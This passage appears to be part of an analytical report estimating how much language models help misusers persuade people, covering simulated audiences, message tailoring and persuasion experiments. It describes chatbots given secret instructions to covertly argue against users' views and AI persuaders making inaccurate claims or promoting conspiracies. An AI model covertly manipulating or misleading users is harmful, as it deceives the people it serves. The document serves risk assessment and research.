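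Choosing 5 of 90 messages gives an intensity of about 2.0. Suppose the true effects have a spread of 1 percentage point. If the model ranks the messages as well as it ranked the Facebook posts (0.96 after correction), the gain is $0.96 \times 1 \times 2.0$, or about 1.9 points. With the preprint's figure for field experiments, 0.33, the gain is only about 0.7 points. The next table shows the gain with fewer or more candidates.

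| Messages chosen | Intensity | Gain at $r = 0.96$ | Gain at $r = 0.33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 of 90 | 2.0 | 1.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 of 900 | 2.8 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

Language models make it easy to go from 10 drafts to 90, but the next tenfold increase helps much less. It may not help at all if the extra drafts are near copies of each other, because that would reduce the spread among the drafts.

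Assessors can easily forget the spread in the messages' true effects, which matters as much as the correlation. If all the candidate messages work about equally well, even a perfect simulated audience is useless. Comparing the model with random choice also overstates its benefit, since few propagandists choose at random. If a propagandist's own hunches had a correlation of 0.2 with the true effects, choosing 5 of 90 messages by hunch would gain 0.4 points over random choice, and a model with a correlation of 0.33 would add less than 0.3 points to that.

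### Health messages and digital twins

Public health researchers have tried the same kind of selection for a good purpose. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated 10 messages about quitting. The researchers built a digital twin of each smoker from a personal profile and 7 of the ratings, then used it to predict the other 3.

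On a five-point scale, the best twins matched the smoker's exact rating 45 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on whether the question was about the message's content, its help with cravings or its help with quitting. Models that weren't given the smoker's earlier ratings did so at most 39 per cent of the time. With the scale reduced to positive, neutral and negative, the twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time.

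Some of the models received only 23 facts about each smoker, including age, ethnicity, income and smoking habits, and their agreement with the real ratings was close to chance. Agreement improved when models received the seven real ratings. Anyone who wanted to use this method for harm would therefore first have to get their targets to rate some messages, or obtain a record of what those people had responded to before. A retailer or social media platform may have such a record, but someone with only a list of names and ages would not.

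Some of that improvement may come from knowing how generously each smoker tends to rate messages. Seven earlier ratings reveal this, which helps to predict the next rating but not to choose between messages. The two conventional statistical models in the comparison used only the smokers' traits, so they could not account for differences in generosity. The digital-twin results discussed earlier had the same problem, in that high accuracy concealed how little the twins captured about individuals. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) likewise reports on a study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

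Han and colleagues' second result is therefore more relevant. They had models choose the best 5 to 25 of the messages, and real smokers had rated the chosen ones higher than a random selection. The chosen messages were rated less than half a point below the best possible selection on the five-point scale.

The study collected ratings of how helpful a message seemed but did not measure whether anyone smoked less. Researchers use such ratings because they are linked to later changes in belief and sometimes in behaviour, but the link is weak. It could be weaker still for deception, because people can say which advice they find helpful but can hardly report in a survey that they have failed to recognise a deceptive message.

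### Simulated focus groups in political campaigns

Political parties have long tested slogans and policies on focus groups, in which a small group of people discuss a subject while a researcher listens. Parties can now simulate a focus group in a fraction of the time. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers party strategists rules for deciding when a simulation is good enough, based on what the party wants to learn, how much damage a wrong answer would do, and how well the simulation is grounded in data about real people.

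In the podcast episode *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Novelli about the rules for using simulated voters. Novelli advises parties not to use simulated groups to find out how voters make sense of politics, because real groups reveal so much through silences and embarrassment. He is more comfortable with using them to test messages, as long as the stakes are low. A party might use a simulation for internal brainstorming, but should not use one to decide whether to enter an alliance. He also warns that outliers, whom models imitate badly, often change other people's minds in politics.

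These rules are sensible for a party, whose mistakes can do lasting damage to its reputation. Much of the caution in *Fake Plastic Voters* would not apply to someone who runs a hundred anonymous accounts. If a message fails, they can delete it and post another, so almost all their decisions are low-stakes. They could tolerate a much less accurate simulation than a party should.

An experiment by the polling company Ipsos during the 2024 British general election shows how far simulated voters can overreact. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* describes AI personas that read statements by their local candidates. Four out of five then preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before, a much larger shift than any real leaflet produces. Summaries of the televised debates had little influence on them. The personas did favour candidates with local ties, which is believable, so a campaign might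 have learned something about what to emphasise even though the effect was unrealistically large. Ipsos cautions that its personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and are most useful early in the creative process.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raised a different worry in the same podcast. If politicians use a simulation to learn what the public thinks and then repeat the results to the public, they may help create the opinions they believe they are reporting, even if they intend no harm.

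### Why not just test on real people?

Campaigns and advertisers already run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a message to randomly chosen people and keep the one that works best. These tests measure real reactions and work on subjects too new for a model to know about, so a sceptic can fairly ask what a simulated audience adds.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, give the best picture of how such testing works in politics. They analysed all 146 advertising experiments that American campaigns had run on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts. The experiments were worth running because common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were not much help in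 predicting which would do best.

That finding supports the objection in one way, because it shows that serious campaigns could already find their best messages. But doing so took large experiments, which averaged about 3,400 respondents each for about four advertisements. A simple experiment with a yes-or-no outcome needs about 39,000 people per message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between two messages. Careful designs need fewer, and someone who only wants to choose better than at random can accept less certainty, but comparing 90 messages would still be a big project. One digital-twin platform has suggested it might charge a cent per simulated respondent. At that price, showing each of the 90 messages to 1,000 simulated people would cost $900.

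A small test on real people can be less reliable than a model's predictions. In the Facebook data, only about a quarter of the measured variance was real, so the measured effects would correlate with the true ones at about 0.51. If the true effects had a spread of 1 point, choosing 5 of 90 posts by that experiment would gain about 1.0 point. Choosing them with GPT-4 would gain 1.9 points if its correlation with the true effects is 0.96, but much less than the experiment if the correlation is really 0.33. A misuser who had never checked the model against real people would not know whether it was more reliable than the experiment.

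Speed is a clearer advantage. A rumour about an explosion or a bank failure may be most valuable in its first hour, before a survey could recruit respondents. *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's website, adds that a campaign can ask simulated voters about things not yet discussed online, cover populations too small for a normal survey, and ask follow-up questions about their reasons. The model also has the least information in these cases, so its quick answers may well be wrong.

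Simulation also offers secrecy, which matters far more to an influence operation than to a political party testing its slogans. If the operation tests a harmful message on real people, any of them might report it, and the test usually involves a survey firm or advertising platform that can refuse the work. A simulation on an open-weight model involves nobody else. It also keeps failed messages from the public, which is a benefit when health researchers use the method but helps propagandists avoid detection.

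An organisation could also combine the two methods by testing a few messages on real people, training a model on the results, as Kolluri and colleagues did, and then simulating reactions to many more messages. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues have put a public demonstration online that forecasts how treatments would affect American adults. To save money, it runs on GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model than the one they tested.

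Simulated audiences make it cheap to test messages, but they do not lower the price of airtime, and a better message is of little use to someone who cannot show it to many people. A gain of 1 percentage point changes about 100 minds in an audience of 10,000 and about 100,000 in an audience of 10 million. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues found that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

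## Measuring what tailoring adds to persuasion

Tailoring became notorious after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in the British referendum on the European Union and the American presidential election in 2016. At the time, campaigns had to pay people to write each version of a message. A language model can write hundreds of versions in minutes, and a demographically faithful one might also predict which version suits each group. How much this helps someone misusing the model depends on how much better tailored versions work than one good message sent to everybody.

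### An experiment with four groups

To measure this, a researcher assigns people at random to four groups, which experimenters call arms. One arm gets no message, and another gets the best untailored message available. People in a third arm get a message tailored to their own traits. Those in the last arm get one tailored to somebody else, so a religious pensioner might read the version written for a young atheist. Suppose that average support for a policy afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, looks like this:

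| Arm | Average support |
|---|---|
| No message | 50 |
| Untailored message | 58 |
| Message tailored to the reader | 59 |
| Message tailored to somebody else | 56 |

Here tailoring adds 1 point, from 58 to 59. Comparing the tailored message only with no message would have shown a 9-point effect, but not whether tailoring had increased or reduced it.

Many studies compare tailored persuasion only with neutral or unrelated material. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), participants report their age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment and politics, and describe a value that matters to them. Every model uses these details, and only the control group reads untailored texts, which are neutral. The design can show which model persuades best, but not whether the personal details helped. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg,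 2026) mentions a preprint by White and colleagues in which people gave more to charity after a tailored chatbot conversation than after an untailored one, but the untailored conversation was about an unrelated topic.

Adding a comparison group that gets untailored messages can change the conclusion. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot tailored its political arguments to people's stated preferences. In a later analysis of the results, tailoring ranked as the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment in which some people got untailored answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

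The comparison includes a wrongly tailored message because an instruction to tailor changes more than how well the message fits the reader. It may also make the text longer or more vivid. If messages tailored to the wrong person also beat the untailored message, fit cannot explain their advantage. The untailored message is still needed to measure the gain from tailoring. In the table, the correctly tailored message beats the wrongly tailored one by 3 points, but the true gain is only 1 point. The other 2 points come from the harm done by the bad match.

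Comparing a tailored message with a weak untailored one can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. In a fair test, the same writer produces both messages from the same instructions, with only the personal details left out for the untailored one. The same effort should also go into choosing the best draft of each. Someone with a simulated audience could use it to pick the best of 90 drafts for the whole population, so tailored messages should be compared with that draft.

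### How many people the experiment needs

The gain is a small difference between two much larger effects, so chance can easily hide it. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gain when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain that is real (the power). Each arm then needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\delta$ is the gain the researcher wants to be able to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both arms. For a gain of 1 point and a standard deviation of 25,

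$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 625}{1} = 9{,}800.$$

Asking people for their opinion before they read the message means the experiment needs far fewer participants. If earlier and later attitudes have a correlation of $\rho$, the earlier ones account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the later ones, leaving only $1-\rho^2$ as noise. With a correlation of 0.8, the remaining share is 0.36, so each arm needs about 3,500 people.

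| Gain to detect | People per arm, later attitudes only | People per arm, using earlier attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 14,100 |

Most experiments on tailoring are far smaller than this. With 150 people per arm and the same assumptions, a researcher could reliably detect a gain only if it were at least about 8 points, or 5 after adjusting for attitudes measured beforehand. An entire persuasive message achieves roughly that much. Finding no significant gain in such an experiment therefore doesn't rule out a small one, and any significant gain is probably an overestimate, because a small gain would reach significance only if it were overestimated.

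### Evidence that tailoring helps

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which 820 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent. When it did, its opponents had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human.

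Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81.7 per cent higher odds mean a smaller increase in the chance itself. If 30 per cent of those who debated a human had moved towards their opponent, 81.7 per cent higher odds would mean 44 per cent, whereas an 81.7 per cent higher chance would mean 55 per cent.

The figure also compares a tailored AI with human debaters, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Without personal information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but by less, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). This result doesn't show that tailoring was crucial, because two estimates can differ very little and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Measuring the effect of tailoring requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information.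 *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception, nevertheless took the result to suggest that tailoring was crucial. The review also states that tailored GPT-4 significantly outperformed all the other conditions, but it gives a figure only for the comparison with humans.

*Successive Training Stages* cites the journal version of the study, published by Salvi and colleagues in 2025, for the claim that tailoring raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent over a persuader without personal data. In the working paper, an almost identical figure is the advantage over human debaters. An assessor who accepted the later description would greatly overestimate the gain from tailoring. According to Yazan and colleagues, the tailored debates also failed to persuade people who held strong opinions.

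Some other studies also found an advantage. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues, published in 2024, in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. The title of *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) indicates a similar result for replies to abusive posts, at least in some cases.

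*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. Language models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Only one of the 12 estimates involved tailoring, so the pooled result cannot settle how much tailoring adds. That estimate came from Salvi and colleagues' debates and was based on 300 participants, under 2 per cent of the total.

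The meta-analysis provides limited evidence about tailoring because Hölbling and colleagues included only studies that compared a model with human persuaders. They would have excluded an experiment that compared only tailored and untailored AI messages, which is the comparison an assessor would want.

### The largest test

The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged 9 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

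The researchers tried three ways of tailoring. The simplest was to tell the model how strongly the participant agreed at the start, and why. The second was to train models on earlier conversations along with the participants' attitudes, reasons and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. The third was to give the same personal data to a "reward model", a second model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be.

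Untailored conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of gains reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.64. The gain is therefore probably real, but only about a twentieth of the effect of the untailored conversations. The 11 comparisons behind the average ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points, so no method of tailoring was clearly much better than the others.

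Hackenburg and colleagues could detect such a small gain because their experiments were large. The largest comparison of tailored with untailored conversations involved about 25,600 people and had a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.20 points. The assumptions in the sample-size example, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8, would give 0.19, so they are realistic.

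Several other changes helped much more than tailoring:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |

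The reward model resembles a simulated audience, because it predicts how people would react to at least 12 possible replies and the chatbot sends the most promising one. However, it was trained on 56,283 real conversations, a dataset few misusers could collect. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the 8.6 points of GPT-4o, a much larger model. It added only 0.63 points for the leading commercial models. Someone who can predict reactions may therefore gain more by choosing better replies for everybody than by tailoring them to each person.

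The study also found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but that those claims were then less likely to be true. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to fabricate information produced more of them without significantly increasing persuasion.

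Smaller studies had already suggested that tailoring adds little. In 2024 Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages with a language model. Argyle and colleagues, whose earlier work introduced algorithmic fidelity, tested several theories of persuasion in a 2025 study. According to Meguellati and colleagues, that study found tailored messages only modestly more persuasive than a well-written general one.

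### Donations, advertisements and a flood barrier

Caffier and colleagues' donation experiments are among the few to include wrongly tailored messages. Each participant saw six short social media posts, one for each of six real cancer charities. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three. Each set of three had one untailored post, one tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone with the opposite profile. Participants could split a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The instructions to GPT-4.5 differed only in the part about the audience, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

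In the first experiment, with 658 Americans, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than untailored ones, while posts tailored to the wrong person raised less. The second experiment had 642 participants and new human writers, who wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves. Tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for untailored posts and 11.0 per cent for wrongly tailored ones. The gain was statistically significant but was only about a quarter of a cent per post. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why the gain appeared only in the second.

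The six posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so a tailored post could take money from another charity without making anyone more generous. The experiment measures which appeal people prefer when they see several together. A charity or fraudster who sent only one appeal might gain less from tailoring it.

In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts out of 7. Untailored posts averaged 4.94, tailored posts 4.93 and wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Without the untailored posts, the experiment would have appeared to show that tailoring adds 0.38 points, when the whole gap came from wrong tailoring lowering the ratings.

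Meguellati and colleagues compared AI and human advertisements in two experiments. In the first, the advertisements were aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism, two personality traits, and the 400 participants chose the AI's version 51.1 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. In the second, the advertisements used appeals meant to work on everyone, such as authority or scarcity, and 800 other participants preferred the AI's version 59.1 per cent of the time. The AI thus had a larger advantage over human writers when the advertisements were not tailored. These results do not measure what tailoring adds, because neither experiment compared a tailored advertisement with an untailored one by the same writer. The second experiment also differed from the first in using images as well as text.

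Tailoring can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues invented a city that was considering a flood barrier, so that none of their 407 British participants would already have an opinion about it. Participants read experts' advice to set aside a budget for the project's risks, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts were exaggerating. The assistant always made the same arguments, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

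The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either analogies or warmth alone made it about 7 points less effective at reducing confidence in the experts, on a scale of 0 to 100. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. These changes in style did not detectably affect decisions. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

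The real loss may be much smaller than 7 points, because the experiment had about 100 people in each arm and could reliably detect only effects of around 9.5 points or more. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer without adding any information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. The assistant told participants that it was using their background, and they may have noticed that it was trying to win them over. Someone who wanted to deceive people would probably make the tailoring less obvious.

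*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested tailoring to how someone feels at the moment, in a tiny experiment with 24 people. They argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In some conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53 per cent of those conversations and 26 per cent of the others.

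Because the researchers added the data and the instructions together, either could have caused the effect. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, so people may have been responding to a more assertive style. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, as in the fourth arm of the ideal experiment, would show whether the user's own measurements mattered. If they did, the danger would depend on access to data from the victim's body and would have little to do with demographic fidelity.

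### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different untailored ones. Current models write good general arguments without personal information, which leaves less for tailoring to improve. A study that uses a weak general message for comparison, or none, will find a larger apparent gain even if its tailored messages are no better than those in other studies.

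The format of the message could also affect how much tailoring adds. A leaflet has to be tailored in advance. In a conversation, people reveal their doubts, and even an untailored chatbot can answer them, so a profile adds only what the person would not have revealed anyway. This may help explain the small gain in the *Science* study, but it can't explain all the results, since Salvi and colleagues' stronger result also came from conversations and some single texts showed no gain.

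Tailoring a message to a trait should also fail if the person doesn't care about that trait. Yazan and colleagues attribute this argument to Teeny and Matz, who recommend using personality or moral values instead of demographics. A 60-year-old who never thinks about her age has no reason to prefer an argument aimed at 60-year-olds. A religious appeal might affect her strongly if faith is central to her life, but not at all if she only ticked a religion on a form. Demographic fidelity is of limited use here because it concerns a group's average answers, not which members care about belonging to the group. Fraud may depend on more practical details, such as which bank the victim uses.

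The most basic limit on tailoring is how similarly people respond to the same messages. Let $T_{mg}$ be the treatment effect of message $m$ on group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of the audience. The largest possible gain from tailoring to groups is

$$\sum_g w_g \max_m T_{mg} \;-\; \max_m \sum_g w_g T_{mg}.$$

The gain from tailoring is the average effect of sending each group the message that works best on it, minus the average effect of sending everyone the single message that works best overall.

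| | Effect on younger people | Effect on older people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about cost | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Message about safety | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Younger people are easier to persuade, but the cost message works best on both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. If the safety message moved older people by 7 points instead of 5, sending each group its best message would produce an average shift of 7.5 points, compared with 7 for the best single message, so tailoring would gain half a point. Tailoring helps only when groups differ in which message works best on them, not just in how easily they are persuaded.

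Such differences seem to be uncommon. In their 2024 preprint on predicting experiments, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that 6.3 per cent of treatment effects varied by gender, 7.2 per cent by ethnicity and 15.4 per cent by political party. Party clearly matters more, but the figures for gender and ethnicity are barely above the roughly 5 per cent that a test at the usual 5 per cent level would flag by chance if there were no variation.

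These percentages may still miss much real variation, because detecting a difference in effect between two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. But the results of the *Science* study point the same way with far larger samples, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their small gain supports theories in which people respond to political messages fairly uniformly. That conclusion covers political arguments among British adults, and responses to a threat or a false offer of help could vary more.

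To benefit from tailoring, a misuser also has to know which message suits which group, and the models in the 2024 preprint predicted these differences only weakly. A wrong prediction can reduce persuasion by more than a right one increases it. In the four-arm example, the right match gains 1 point over the untailored message and the wrong match loses 2, so a model would have to match people correctly more than two thirds of the time to improve on the untailored message. If it were right only half of the time, the campaign would do half a point worse than if it had not tailored at all.

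## Judging whether persuasion in experiments carries over to real life

Tailoring adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, but even the untailored conversations in the *Science* study moved opinions by 8.5 points. The participants had agreed to take part, while in ordinary life most people ignore a stranger who wants to discuss a policy. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much of an experimental effect would remain outside the experiment.

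### AI against champion debaters

The strongest laboratory result comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

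The human persuaders were chosen for their skill or experience, and the elite debaters also had time to prepare and money to win. All 56 of these debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and recruited from roughly the top tenth, and they hired professional canvassers who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

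| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching helped by about 1 point, which could easily be chance. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

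### Information volume and knowledge of the listener

Debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points, but their sense that it understood them fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. (A figure that high is less remarkable than it looks, since averaging over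 hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individual listeners.)

The handicap shows that the AI's lead depended on its speed and length, but it doesn't prove that facts were responsible, because a 50-word reply also has less room for examples, reassurance or a proper answer to an objection. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so facts are the most likely explanation.

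Knowledge of the listener seems to have mattered much less. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans in nearly every demographic, political and psychological subgroup. For arguments about policy, a misuser therefore probably gains more from a model that produces a lot of content quickly than from one that imitates the listener's group well.

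Unfortunately, information doesn't have to be true to persuade. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and how much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner did. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. The models could raise belief in the theory substantially, and could also lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory.

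### Donations and lasting effects

Participants can change a number on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

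That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. The canvassers also had to work by text, without being seen or heard.

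In another experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. This is compatible with the earlier result if Cheung's chatbots were giving advice and not trying to raise money, but it still shows that people can find an AI convincing without acting on what it says.

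Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

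### Conversations with voters in three countries

People know and care more about a presidential candidate than about most policies. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could still persuade people about candidates. A chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

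In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, reports that this was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements. It gives the pro-Trump chatbot's effect on likely Harris voters as 1.51 points, while Polskie Radio's *AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads* (2025), which interviewed one of the researchers, gives it as 2.3 points. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

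The effect was even larger in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. The effect may therefore be smallest in the contests voters have heard most about, which also attract the most propaganda.

These experiments support the idea that persuasion comes mostly from information. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by 78 per cent in Poland and by more than half in Canada. The chatbots also tailored their arguments, so the headline figures include any gain from tailoring.

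In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. But they doubt that the results carry over directly, because voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and hear competing messages. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the study can't show what happens when an assistant slips arguments into conversations about other things.

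### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and the other features of commercial ones. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

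One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

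| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. That was after the researchers had been disappointed by the first five weeks and had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more chances to raise it.

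Rarity can't explain the whole difference, though. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only people who had one, the effect on them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

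Timing also explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the same calculation gives 0.14 standard deviations. These people may differ from the rest, so this only hints that some of the effect had faded. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

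Users seemed to notice something was wrong, as they were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that instructed its chatbot to argue harder would risk losing more users.

The experiment covered a single policy that few politicians discuss, on which opinions should be fairly easy to change. The effect might be even smaller in a fiercely contested election. But it could also be larger in real life, because the instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material. The experiment also didn't test whether a chatbot would be more persuasive if it posed as a member of the user's own group, which is the most important question for demographic fidelity.

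### From a million contacts to 400 lasting changes

The number of people whose minds a campaign changes for good is roughly

$$L = N \times c \times d \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of people contacted, $c$ the share who have a real conversation, $d$ the share of those who change their minds because of it, and $s$ the share of the changes that last. Suppose that a campaign contacts a million people and 1 per cent of them converse. That gives 10,000 conversations. If a 10-point shift means that 10 per cent of these people change sides, 1,000 do so at first, and if 40 per cent of the changes last, the campaign ends up with 400.

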